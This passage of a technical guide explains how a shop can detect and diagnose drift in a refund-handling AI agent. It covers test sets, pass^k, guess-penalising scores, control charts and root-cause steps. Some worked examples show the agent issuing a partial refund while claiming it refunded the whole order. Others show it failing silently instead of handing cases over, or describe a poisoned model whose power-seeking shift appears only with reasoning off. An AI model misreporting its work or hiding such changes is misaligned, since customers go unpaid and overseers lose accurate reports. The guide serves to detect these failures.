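*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) describes a case closer to the shop's, an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of people a month. A full run of its 519 test questions took about three hours. The researchers sorted the questions by difficulty, divided the list into 200 roughly equal bands and took the middle question from each. Over 287 later runs, the score on those 200 questions differed from the full score by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for 200 random questions. An adaptive method, which chose each question based on earlier answers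 in the same run, reduced the error to 1.0 point. They still adopted the fixed set because it was simpler to run and let developers compare the same questions from one run to the next. They didn't measure how often the smaller set would miss a real decline.

For the refund agent, a reasonable mix might be 140 tasks that it passes 98% of the time and 60 that it passes about 71% of the time. Together these give the baseline of 180 passes.

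Tasks that the agent never passes need checking before anyone discards them. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is usually broken. If the task is sound, it belongs in a capability set, which measures what the agent can't yet do and should start with a low pass rate. A regression set measures whether the agent can still do what it did before, and Anthropic expects the agent to pass nearly all of it. The shop's drift set is a regression set with some harder tasks added to make it more sensitive to drift.

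Suppose the shop wants its agent to handle exchanges across two orders, and the agent passes 3 of 20 such tasks. Those 20 tasks start in the capability set. Once the agent passes them reliably, they can move into the next version of the drift set, which Anthropic calls graduation. Mixing the two sets from the start would be a mistake because better results on exchanges could cancel out worse results on refunds.

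Choosing tasks by their pass rates can create a drop in scores that looks like drift. Suppose the shop keeps only tasks that the agent passed five times out of five. A task with a true pass rate of 90% has a 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% chance of being kept. Afterwards the agent will still pass it 90% of the time, so the score will seem to have fallen from 100% even though the agent hasn't changed. The shop should therefore choose tasks using one batch of runs and take the baseline from a new batch.

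### Passing once and passing every time

Two agents can both average 90% and behave very differently. The first passes the same 180 of the 200 tasks every time and always fails the other 20. The second has a 90% chance of passing each task. The shop can learn which requests the first agent gets wrong and send those to staff, but it can't do this with the second, because any request might fail.

Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k to capture this difference. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of a task, averaged over the tasks. For k = 5, the first agent scores 90% and the second scores 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance of succeeding at least once in k runs. For k = 5, the first agent scores 90% and the second scores 99.999%, so pass@k ranks the unpredictable agent higher.

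With n runs of a task and c successes, the estimates for that task are:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose the agent passes the coat task in four of five runs. There are ten ways to choose three of those runs, and four of them include only passes, so pass^3 is 4 ÷ 10 = 40%. Every choice of three includes at least one pass, so pass@3 is 100%.

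In the original tau-bench tests, GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail tasks on a single try, but its pass^8, the chance of passing a task on all eight tries, was only about 25%. With a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸ ≈ 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally. GPT-4o is old and current agents score higher, but researchers still use the measure, for example in *CAST* (2026).

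Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, such as a program that proposes several solutions and tests them. A refund customer gets only one run, so pass^k suits the refund agent better. With k = 5, it measures the chance that five customers with the same problem all get the right result.

If the agent changed from the first pattern to the second between March and June, its average would stay at 90% while pass^5 fell from 90% to 59%. The shop would miss this change if it charted only the average. But pass^k exaggerates small changes. When the pass rate on a task falls from 98% to 96%, pass^8 falls from 85% to 72%. Both measures come from the same runs, so the larger drop is not stronger evidence of a decline. The shop should chart both the average and pass^k.

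### A score that doesn't reward guessing

The pass/fail scoring used so far treats a needless handover the same as a silent failure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of grading encourages models to guess. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero, any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

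For example, after the prompt told the refund agent to hand over fewer cases, honest failures fell from 8 to 4 per 100 requests and silent failures rose from 2 to 6. Correct answers stayed at 90, so a count of correct answers would not show the change.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence level t, below which the agent shouldn't answer. A correct result earns +1, an honest failure earns 0, and a wrong result earns −t/(1 − t). If the agent has a probability c of being right, the expected score for answering is:

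c × 1 − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is the better choice when this is greater than 0, the score for admitting failure. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t. Expanding both sides gives c − ct > t − ct, so the condition is c > t.

With t = 0.9, each wrong result subtracts 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 points. The original agent scores 90 − (2 × 9) = 72 per 100 requests, and the altered one scores 90 − (6 × 9) = 36.

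| t | Penalty for a wrong result | Score for 90/8/2 | Score for 90/4/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 88 | 84 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 84 | 72 |
| 0.86 | 6 | 78 | 54 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 72 | 36 |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

The shop can derive the threshold t from its own costs. An honest failure costs $20 and a silent one $140, so attempting a refund is cheaper than handing it over when (1 − c) × $140 < $20, or when c is above about 0.86. The matching penalty is 6 points. If the shop found silent failures within a week, each would cost only $35, and the threshold would fall to about 0.43. A shop that chooses 0.9 treats a silent failure as if it cost $200. The shop must keep its chosen threshold fixed, because a new penalty changes every score.

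Some failures don't belong in the formula. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) separates failures with a defensible price, such as a refund issued in error, from harms it places under a strict limit, such as the disclosure of sensitive personal data. If the refund agent sends one customer's medical details to another, the shop should raise an alarm no matter how many refunds the agent handled correctly.

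An outcome counts as correct if it matches the end state in the answer key. Putting a case in the staff queue earns +1 when the payment service is down and stays down, and 0 when the agent could have completed the refund. The rule still doesn't account for the size of an error, so a mistaken $5 refund counts as much as a mistaken $500 one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call their three categories "a false trichotomy".

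They also recommend stating the threshold in the instructions, so that the model can account for the penalty. A team monitoring drift should do this only if the live agent gets the same instruction. Otherwise the test measures a more cautious agent than the one customers use. The shop can still apply the penalty when it adds up the results.

The single score is convenient for a chart, but the three counts should appear beside it. With a penalty of 9, one extra silent failure lowers the score by as much as nine correct results becoming handovers, and only the counts show which happened.

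### Keeping the set valid

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes two opposite ways a fixed test set goes out of date. Either the system gains new behaviour that no task covers, or the tasks come to fit the system's known good answers so closely that they hide real declines. The paper recommends adding tasks over time and keeping snapshots of the set.

Expired answers are the simplest problem. When the shop cuts its return window from 60 days to 30, the correct answer to a request on day 45 changes from a refund to a refusal. If the live system prompt contains the new rule, the agent refuses correctly but fails the test because the answer key is out of date. If the agent reads the policy from the frozen page, it still passes, but the task tests a rule the shop no longer uses. The answer key should therefore list the policy clause each answer depends on and the person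 who maintains that answer, so that person can find every affected task when a clause changes.

Leakage occurs when the agent has access to the tasks or answers outside the test. Liu recounts that HAL withdrew one agent's results after finding benchmark tasks among the worked examples in its prompt. A developer at the shop could cause the same problem by pasting a good conversation from the test set into the system prompt. Tasks can also leak through the agent's memory, or through the shop's logs if a model provider trains on them. Searching the prompt, the memory and the example files for the set's invented order numbers will find direct copies, though not paraphrases. The shop can't inspect the provider's training data, so it should keep test runs out of any data it agrees to share.

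Tuning the agent to the test set does similar damage without any copying. A developer sees that the agent fails the task about a gift bought with two cards, adds a sentence to the prompt to cover that case, and does the same for eleven other failures. The score rises from 180 to 192, but customers with slightly different problems see no improvement.

A hidden second set can expose this. The shop might write 60 more tasks by the same procedure, keep them from the people who edit the agent, and run them once a month. If the score on the open set rises from 90% to 96% while the score on the hidden set stays at 90%, the improvement probably doesn't extend beyond the tasks the developers could see. Once a developer has studied a failure on a hidden task, that task is no longer useful as a hidden check, so the shop should move it to the open set and write a new hidden task to replace it.

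When the shop replaces tasks, it needs to run both versions of the set on the same agent for a while. Suppose version 2 replaces 20 expired tasks, and in the same week the agent passes an average of 180 tasks on version 1 and 172 on version 2. The eight-task difference comes from the set, so 172 becomes the baseline for later runs of version 2. Without the overlap, the shop could mistake harder tasks for drift, or miss a real decline because the new tasks were easier. The 180 unchanged tasks also provide a continuous record.

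If only the grader changes, the shop can apply the old and new graders to the same saved runs and list every task whose verdict differs. Liu recommends publishing such a list with each new grader. But regrading can also fail silently. In tau2-bench's telecom tasks, the regrading program didn't recognise the type of agent in four files and rebuilt their test environments without some of the tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the program raised no error. Before trusting a new grader, the shop should confirm that the old one still reproduces the old scores, then read the runs whose verdicts differ.

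The set also becomes less useful as the agent improves. If a new model passes all 60 medium tasks almost every time, the set can still reveal breakage but has lost most of its sensitivity to a slight loss of ability. She and Lin advise measuring task difficulty again after a major change to the agent or a lasting shift in the results of individual questions. Someone has to be responsible for this work, and Anthropic found that it worked best for a dedicated team to run the testing software while product teams and subject experts contributed most of the tasks. In the shop, an engineer would maintain the test copy and a refund specialist would decide the right answers.

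## Running the set on a schedule and telling drift from noise

The refund shop now has 200 tasks, graders it has checked, and a baseline of 180 passes. One Monday the agent passes 174, so its score drops from 90% to 87%. The shop has to decide whether the agent has got worse or the drop is due to chance. If the pass rate on live requests fell by the same amount, 30 more customers per 1,000 would get a bad result. Drops of this size are easy to overlook, and Anthropic was late to find one of about 3%.

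### What one run can show

The standard error measures how far a score typically lands from its long-run average by chance. For a share p of n tasks, the binomial formula gives:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.021

That is 2.1 percentage points, or about four tasks. An unchanged agent would score between 172 and 188 in about 95% of weeks, and 174 or lower in about one week in ten. Monday's result is therefore weak evidence that the agent has changed.

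Scores on single tasks are even noisier. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports that one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another.

Noise remains even when teams set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to GPT-4o mini at temperature zero and got about 24 different answers per 100 runs. The answers differed in wording, which may be harmless. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured correctness by running coding agents in twelve configurations ten times each on the same 500 software tasks. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and temperature zero didn't reduce the variation.

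In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model produced the same first 93 tokens (word fragments), then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

Temperature zero can also change what the test measures. One of the agents solved 31.4% of tasks at its normal temperature and 20.4% at zero. The shop should test at the temperature it uses for customers.

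### How many tasks it takes to detect a three-point drop

The shop first has to choose the smallest drop it wants to detect, the false-alarm rate it will accept, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a real drop of that size. Three points, 5% and 80% are reasonable choices. If the two runs used different tasks, each would need:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.87 × 0.13) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,770 tasks

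An unchanged agent's score will move by more than 1.96 standard errors, up or down, only 5% of the time. The 0.84 adds enough margin for a real three-point drop to exceed that threshold 80% of the time.

A fixed set needs fewer tasks because the shop can compare each task with itself. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired comparison because it gives a more precise answer at no extra cost. Suppose 7% of tasks change result between the two runs, with 5% going from pass to fail and 2% from fail to pass. The net drop is still three points, but now:

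n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.07 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 610 tasks

McNemar's test is the usual test for such pairs. It ignores every task that gave the same result twice. If the agent hasn't changed, each remaining task is as likely to have got worse as better, like a coin toss. With b tasks worse and c tasks better, the test computes:

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Of 610 tasks, about 30 would get worse and 12 better, which gives 18² ÷ 42 ≈ 7.7. At the same rates, 10 of the shop's 200 tasks would get worse and 4 better, which gives 6² ÷ 14 ≈ 2.6. A fair coin tossed 14 times splits at least that unevenly about 18% of the time, so Monday's drop isn't significant on this test either.

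The figure of 610 also assumes a fairly steady agent. If an unchanged agent passes a task with probability p, its result on that task differs between two runs with probability 2p(1 − p). The shop's agent passes each of 140 easy tasks 98% of the time and each of 60 medium tasks 71% of the time, so about 30 results, or 15% of the set, would change between any two runs. At that rate, a paired comparison of single runs needs about 1,310 tasks. The shop can find its own rate by comparing two baseline runs.

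### Why a fixed set varies less than the formula says

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of chance in a score: which questions are in the test, and how the model happens to answer them. The binomial formula includes both. When the shop runs the same tasks every week, of these, only the second can change the score.

Suppose the agent always passes 160 of the tasks and passes the other 40 half the time. It still averages 180 passes, but the 160 add no variation:

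standard error = √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 200 ≈ 0.016

That is 1.6 points instead of 2.1. For the shop's own mix of 140 easy and 60 medium tasks, the same calculation gives 1.9 points. The difference was larger for one of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, which solved 63.5% of its 500 tasks on average. The binomial formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points, but the standard deviation of the agent's ten scores was 1.1.

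The smaller figure applies only to questions about this set. If the shop wants to say how well its agent handles edge cases in general, the choice of tasks matters again.

The shop cannot calculate in advance how many of its tasks are uncertain, so it should base its alarm limits on repeated baseline runs. The simplest method is to run the set 20 times and calculate the standard deviation of the 20 totals, though an estimate from 20 runs is typically off by about 16%. A more precise method is to estimate p(1 − p) for each task from the same runs, add these up and take the square root. In a simulated example with 100 questions and five runs, Wang found that the variance estimate from the totals was about 500 times as variable as the question-by-question estimate.

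The precise method assumes that tasks pass or fail independently within a run. But an overloaded server can make many tasks fail together, and the run totals then vary more than the task-by-task figure predicts. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that scores for the same unmodified model differed by up to about three points between rented servers. The shop should therefore spread its baseline runs over several weeks and calculate the variation from both the task-by-task results and the run totals. If the run totals give a clearly larger figure, the shop should use that figure to set the limits.

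*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points in the coding experiment is not universal, and recommends that teams measure their own spread before treating a change of two or three points as real.

### Repeats and related tasks

Running every task several times and averaging the results reduces the noise without any new tasks. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of repeats. Kaplan uses 2.8 standard errors as the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change that a test at the 5% level detects 80% of the time. For the shop's set, with a baseline average measured so often that its own error is negligible, this gives:

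| Runs per task | Task runs | Standard error | Minimum detectable drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1.9 points | 5.4 points |
| 2 | 400 | 1.4 points | 3.8 points |
| 4 | 800 | 1.0 points | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.6 points | 1.7 points |

Four runs per task are enough to detect a three-point drop. Pairing and averaging work best together. Wang estimates that on a coding test with 164 questions, the gap between two typical models must be 11 points to be significant with neither method, 8 points with one, and 2 to 4 points with both.

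Repeats can't replace a varied set, however. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Much of the remaining noise comes from the choice of questions, and more repeats don't reduce it.

Tasks that resemble each other cause a similar problem. Suppose the shop's 200 tasks are 50 situations, each worded four ways. If all four wordings always pass or fail together, the set contains only 50 independent observations, and the binomial standard error is 4.2 points instead of 2.1. Miller calculated standard errors with and without correcting for this grouping on published tests that contain related questions. The corrected standard error was three times as large on a reading test with several questions per passage, and nearly twice as large on a mathematics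 test that repeats each question in several languages.

The shop could read too much into a cluster of failures. If all four wordings of one gift return start to fail, McNemar's test counts four tasks that got worse, though they all describe the same situation. For most questions, Kaplan used six paraphrases written by a language model and treated each question as one piece of evidence. The shop can do the same by averaging the results for each situation's four wordings, then comparing results by situation.

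### A chart with a fixed limit

Comparing each week with the week before is a poor way to catch gradual drift. An agent that loses one task every two weeks never shows a notable drop from one run to the next, but after a year it has lost 26 tasks. A control chart, which comes from factory quality control, compares every run with the same baseline. The shop can build one like this:

1. Take the average number of failures in the baseline runs, which is 20.
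2. Take the standard deviation of that number. The binomial formula gives 4.2, and the shop would replace this with its own measurement.
3. Set the alarm limit three standard deviations above the average: 20 + (3 × 4.24) = 32.7, so the alarm goes off at 33 failures.
4. Set a lower limit in the same way, at 7 failures.
5. Plot one point a week and leave the limits alone.

The lower limit matters because a sudden drop in the failure rate may mean that a grader has broken or that the answers have leaked into the prompt. The limits are conventionally three standard deviations from the average rate, as in University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart*, a guide to charting proportions.

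The average run length is the average number of runs before an alarm. It equals one divided by the chance of an alarm in each run, as SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* explains. An unchanged agent reaches 33 failures in about 0.3% of weeks, so the shop would see a false alarm roughly once in 340 weeks. If the agent gets three points worse and averages 26 failures, the chance of an alarm rises to only 9% a week, and the alarm takes about 11 weeks on average. If failures double to 40, the chance of an alarm in the first week is 91%.

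### A chart that adds up small excesses

Five weeks with 27, 22, 29, 25 and 28 failures would set off no alarm on that chart, although together they are far above an average of 20. A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) adds such excesses up. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a software manual, recommends it for small shifts and gradual drift. Each week the shop calculates:

new sum = old sum + failures − 23, or zero if the result is negative

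The alarm goes off when the sum exceeds 12. A higher limit would mean fewer false alarms but slower detection. The 23 that the chart subtracts is halfway between the normal 20 failures and the 26 that the shop wants to detect. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a chart that subtracts the halfway value detects the target shift faster than any other chart with the same false-alarm rate. Without the floor at zero, a long good spell would build up a large negative sum, and a later decline would have to cancel it before the alarm could go off.

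In this invented example, the agent gets worse after week 4:

| Week | Failures | Failures − 23 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 19 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 21 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 27 | +4 | 4 |
| 6 | 22 | −1 | 3 |
| 7 | 29 | +6 | 9 |
| 8 | 25 | +2 | 11 |
| 9 | 28 | +5 | 16 (alarm) |

An alarm typically comes five weeks after the change. The two charts have roughly similar false-alarm rates, about one every 340 weeks for the fixed limit and one every 250 weeks for the cumulative sum. All these run lengths are approximations that assume tasks are independent and equally likely to fail. Server trouble that affects many tasks at once would make false alarms more common, but results from a fixed test set vary less, which would make them rarer.

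In a simulation in *GeomHerd* (2026), a paper on herding in financial markets, a cumulative sum also detected slow linear drift sooner than a fixed limit. With false-alarm rates matched, it took a median of 28 steps, compared with 49 for the fixed limit.

The shop should keep both charts, since the fixed limit detects a sudden breakdown a little sooner. Together they would give a false alarm at most about once in 145 weeks. When either chart gives an alarm, the first step is to run the set five more times before anyone edits the agent. Those five runs will average about 20 failures, give or take 1.7, if the alarm was false, and about 26 if the decline is real.

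### Silent failures on their own chart

Neither chart would show the change that cost the shop most, when a new prompt turned honest failures into silent ones. Suppose 16 of the 20 expected failures in the test set are honest and 4 are silent, the same proportions as in the live shop. After the prompt change, 8 are honest and 12 are silent, but the total is still 20.

A separate chart of silent failures catches this quickly. If the alarm goes off at 10 silent failures in a week, an unchanged agent will trigger it in about 0.7% of weeks. If the silent failure rate rises from 2% to 6%, the chance of an alarm in the first week is about 77%.

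The three-standard-deviation rule also gives a limit of 10, since 4 + (3 × 1.98) = 9.9. But counts of rare events are unusually high more often than a symmetrical bell curve would predict, so false alarms are more than twice as common as on the chart of all failures. SAS's *PCHART Statement*, another software manual, describes how to set limits directly from a chosen probability instead. If the shop wants no more than one false alarm in 300 weeks, it has to raise the limit to 11, which lowers the chance of catching the change in the first week to about two in three.

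This chart needs graders that record more than pass or fail.

### Setting and testing the limits

A limit that produces fewer false alarms usually takes longer to detect drift, so the shop should decide in advance how many false alarms it can tolerate. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits models that predict patients' medical risks, tried three alarm thresholds on 48 streams of data with a planted change, and none detected the change in every stream. The paper recommends no default threshold, because choosing one well requires a target false-alarm rate, fixed in advance and calibrated on data from a period without drift.

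*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) chooses each detector's threshold by running the detector on streams without drift and keeping the most sensitive setting whose false-alarm rate stays under the target. The shop can simulate such streams. A program randomly draws a pass or a fail for each task according to the baseline pass rate, then adds up the week's failures. After thousands of simulated weeks, the shop can see how often each limit would have triggered a false alarm.

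One of Kaplan's two checks on the whole procedure is a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same unchanged model. On one group of questions, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. If the shop compares one half of its baseline runs with the other and keeps getting "significant" results, its standard errors are too small.

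The other check is to cause drift on purpose, which applies Wu's sabotage validation to a chart. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice containing a rising share of subtly harmful answers and measured how large that share had to be before the test detected a change. The shop could delete the line about confirmation numbers from the test copy's system prompt and count the runs until an alarm.

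Kaplan's experiment also gives a reason to test with the live agent's exact settings. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, one model looked unchanged as long as it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, it gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often on questions about seeking resources or power. A business that tests with reasoning on but serves customers with reasoning off could miss a decline of that size.

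### Many charts and many looks

More charts mean more false alarms. If the shop keeps six charts, for the total, the four task groups and the silent failures, and each has a 0.3% chance of a false alarm per week, it will get a false alarm about once every 57 weeks. With twenty charts, it would get one about every 17 weeks. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of charts. A shop that accepts one false alarm a year, or about 2% a week, can allow each of six charts about 0.3%.

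The correction makes each chart less sensitive, so the shop should reserve alarms for a few measures and use the others to investigate. But with too few measures, it can miss a real change. In Kaplan's early test, a single score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't move, even though two of the seven shifted clearly.

Small groups also need their own alert limits. Suppose a manager asks for an alert whenever any score falls by five points. In the group of 30 requests that the agent should decline or hand over, the agent normally fails two. Two more failures would lower the score by nearly seven points, and this happens by chance about one week in seven. For the whole set, a five-point drop happens by chance about one week in 60.

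Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, found the same problem in tools that monitor a model's input data. In 30 simulated days without drift, a popular index with its standard threshold raised an alarm every day when each batch had 50 records, but on fewer than two days when each batch had 200. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms, but the detailed results list the same number with and without it, so they are poor evidence for how well it works.

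Many chart programs offer extra rules that raise an alarm for patterns on a single chart, such as a long run of points on one side of the average. NCSS's *P Charts* warns that using several of these rules makes the average time to a false alarm very short.

Repeated significance tests cause false alarms in the same way. If the shop tests every week at the 5% level, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten weeks and about a 93% chance in a year. The risk grows faster if a developer reruns the set until the result looks significant.

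A sequential test allows someone to look after every task because its limits take the repeated looks into account. To decide between a failure rate of 10% and one of 13%, the tester keeps a running total:

- For each failure, add ln(0.13 ÷ 0.10) = 0.262.
- For each pass, add ln(0.87 ÷ 0.90) = −0.034.
- Stop and conclude that the agent has got worse if the total rises above ln(0.80 ÷ 0.05) = 2.77.
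- Stop and conclude that it hasn't if the total falls below ln(0.20 ÷ 0.95) = −1.56.

These limits give about a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the decline. The test needs about 310 task runs on average if the agent is unchanged and 410 if it has got worse, compared with about 670 for a fixed-length test with the same error rates. The tasks have to run in random order, or a batch of easy ones at the start could end the test too soon.

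The cumulative sum comes from this test. In a week of 200 tasks, the passes and failures cancel out at about 23 failures, which is the number the chart subtracts.

### How often to run the set

More frequent runs shorten the time to detection but cost more. Suppose each task costs $0.50 to run, so the whole set costs $100. Suppose also that the prompt that turns honest failures into silent ones costs the shop an extra $4,800 per week in use. Because the change can happen at any time between two runs, and the chart of silent failures needs 1.3 runs on average to catch it, the average delay is about 0.8 of the interval between runs.

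| Interval | Testing cost per year | Average delay | Extra cost per incident | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | $36,500 | 0.8 days | $550 | 2.7 |
| Weekly | $5,200 | 5.6 days | $3,900 | 0.4 |
| Every four weeks | $1,300 | 22.5 days | $15,500 | 0.1 |

Moving from four-weekly to weekly runs costs $3,900 a year and saves about $11,600 per incident, so it pays if there is more than one incident every three years. Moving from weekly to daily runs costs another $31,300 a year and saves about $3,300 more per incident, so it pays only if there are more than nine incidents a year, even before counting the time staff spend on extra false alarms. A shop whose agent handles 100,000 requests a week instead of 1,000 would lose a hundred times as much per incident, so daily or even hourly runs would be cheap by comparison.

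A small daily run is a good compromise. The shop could run 30 of its easy tasks every day for $15 and raise an alarm if four or more fail. An unchanged agent would trigger the alarm about once a year. If a fault spoiled one task attempt in ten, the alarm would go off in about two days, and if the agent stopped working altogether, the alarm would go off the same day. The shop would still need the weekly run of all 200 tasks, because a slight loss of ability barely changes the results on easy tasks.

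The total number of task runs matters most for detecting slow drift. Seven daily runs of 29 tasks give about as much information as one weekly run of 200, if the week's results are counted together and the daily samples together cover the whole set. Spreading the tasks over the week also limits how much one bad hour on a server can affect the week's score.

### Runs triggered by a release

The shop should run the set before customers get a new model version, an edited prompt or an updated tool, rather than wait for the weekly run. The weekly run is still necessary because a provider can change its servers without telling anyone.

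A release also allows a better comparison, since both versions are available. The shop can run them side by side on the same day, so that any trouble on shared servers affects both. The number of runs each version needs is:

runs = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (drop)²

With a standard deviation of 1.9 points and a drop of 3 points, this comes to seven runs of the whole set per version, or $1,400 for both versions. Smaller drops take many more runs to detect. On the 500 coding tasks, where a typical standard deviation was 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference takes 9 runs per version and a one-point difference takes 36. If the shop reuses 20 stored baseline runs for the old version, four runs of the new one are enough to detect a three-point drop, but any change in the servers since the baseline runs then also affects the comparison.

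A new version can be worse than the old one even when the test finds no significant difference. Suppose the new version averages 179 passes over four runs, against 180 in the 20 baseline runs. The difference is −0.5 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.2 to +1.2. Kaplan would report an equivalence bound of 2.2 points, because ±2.2 is the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the whole interval. A manager can then decide whether a drop of up to 2.2 points is acceptable.

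Results from release tests shouldn't go on the weekly chart, and neither should results from extra runs prompted by customer complaints. These runs happen when people already suspect a problem, so they would distort a series meant to show ordinary weeks.

Once the shop adopts a better version, it needs new limits. If the new agent normally fails 14 tasks, a rise to 20 would not set off an alarm on a chart that still treats 20 as normal. But resetting the baseline at every release can hide a slow decline. An agent that loses one task at each of twelve releases passes every comparison and ends up six points worse. The shop should also keep a long-term chart against the original baseline for as long as it uses the same version of the test set.

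## Finding out what changed

An alarm on one of the refund shop's charts means that the agent fails more of the 200 test tasks than it used to. The cause could be the model, the provider's service, the harness, a tool, or the test itself. Five steps, in this order, rule out the cheap explanations before the expensive ones:

1. Run the set five more times to confirm the alarm.
2. Check the grader and the test data. Apply today's graders to saved runs from the last good week and confirm that the verdicts match the old ones. Compare the frozen records, the policy page and the test clock with stored copies.
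3. List every change since the last good run, including those that look harmless: prompt edits, settings, software libraries, tools, model versions and notices from the provider.
4. Put one component back to its old version, rerun the set, and repeat for each item on the list.
5. Read the runs of the tasks whose results changed.

### A lookup that began to stop at ten items

One Monday the agent fails 34 tasks, enough to trigger the fixed-limit chart, which raises an alarm at 33. Five more runs end with 33, 36, 34, 32 and 35 failures, an average of 34 against the usual 20, so the decline is real. The graders give last week's runs the same verdicts as before, and the frozen records match their stored copy.

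The list of changes has three entries. On Tuesday a developer added a sentence about tone to the system prompt. On Thursday the team that maintains the order database updated the lookup tool. On Friday an automatic update replaced a library in the harness. The test copy's records are frozen, but it runs the same lookup code as the live shop, so all three changes reached the test.

| Version under test | Runs | Average failures |
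|---|---|---|
| Everything current | 6 | 34 |
| Old system prompt, rest current | 3 | 33 |
| Old library, rest current | 3 | 35 |
| Old lookup, rest current | 3 | 21 |
| New lookup, rest old | 3 | 34 |

The average of three runs typically varies by about two tasks, so the prompt and the library made no detectable difference. The last row confirms that the new lookup lowers the score even without the other changes. This check matters because changes can interact. If the old prompt had told the agent to ask for a second page whenever a list stopped at ten items, and Tuesday's edit had deleted that line, restoring either the prompt or the lookup would have repaired the score. An engineer who stopped after the first successful fix would not have learned that the other change was also part of the cause.

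The twelve extra runs cost $1,200. With sixteen changes on the list, the engineer could find a single cause in four rounds by restoring eight at once, then four of whichever eight include the cause, and so on.

The engineer reads the runs to find out why the agent failed, looking for tasks that it passed in nearly all of the 20 baseline runs but failed in all six recent ones. A task with a normal pass rate of 71% has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing six times in a row. Comparing one good run with one bad run would mostly turn up noise, because any two runs of an unchanged agent differ on about 30 tasks by chance.

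In each of the fourteen tasks that qualify, the order has more than ten items and the refund depends on an item after the tenth. Four other tasks involve long orders, but their customers ask about items near the top of the list, and the agent still passes them. The new lookup returns the first ten items and puts the rest on a second page, with nothing in its output to indicate that there are more. On order 7215, with no planned fault, the agent now refunds $200 instead of $280 and writes that it has refunded the whole order.

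The engineer fixes this by adding the label recommended earlier, "10 of 14 items shown", and a way to request the rest. They then rerun the test set and search the live payment records since Thursday for refunds on orders of more than ten items, because some of those customers are still owed money.

### Pinned versions and a frozen reference agent

Restoring the old lookup was easy because the shop had kept the code. The shop can't keep a copy of a commercial model, but it can pin one by requesting a dated version instead of a general name that the provider may redirect to newer versions. Pinning lets the shop choose when to upgrade and lets it test the new version first.

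The shop extends the idea to everything else by keeping a frozen reference agent, a complete copy of the agent from when the baseline was taken. The copy has the same pinned model, prompt, harness and tool code, and the shop runs it on the test set alongside the live agent.

| Live agent | Reference agent | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Declines | Steady | The shop's own changes, including any model upgrade it chose |
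| Declines | Declines | Whatever both share: the provider's service, the test records, the graders |
| Steady | Declines | The old model version or the servers that run it |
| Steady | Steady | If customers still complain: new kinds of request, a new policy, or live data that the test copy lacks |

On that Monday, the reference agent would have failed about 20 tasks and the live agent 34. The difference would have pointed to the shop's own changes, and finding it would have cost a few runs at $100 each.

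When both agents decline, the table is less helpful. A pinned name is the provider's promise to keep serving the same model, and the shop can't inspect the servers. The provider may have altered the model, compressed it to save money, moved it to other hardware or sent requests to the wrong machines, as happened to some Claude users in 2025. Pins also expire. In 2023, the article *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* criticized OpenAI for keeping dated versions available for only a few months, after which developers had to switch to another version.

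The shop can narrow the search by running a second reference agent on its own computer, using an open-weight model, which anyone can download. This agent needs to score consistently, even if it handles refunds poorly. If its score drops too, the fault is probably in the test copy or the graders. If its score holds steady while the other two agents' scores fall, the most likely cause is a change by the provider.

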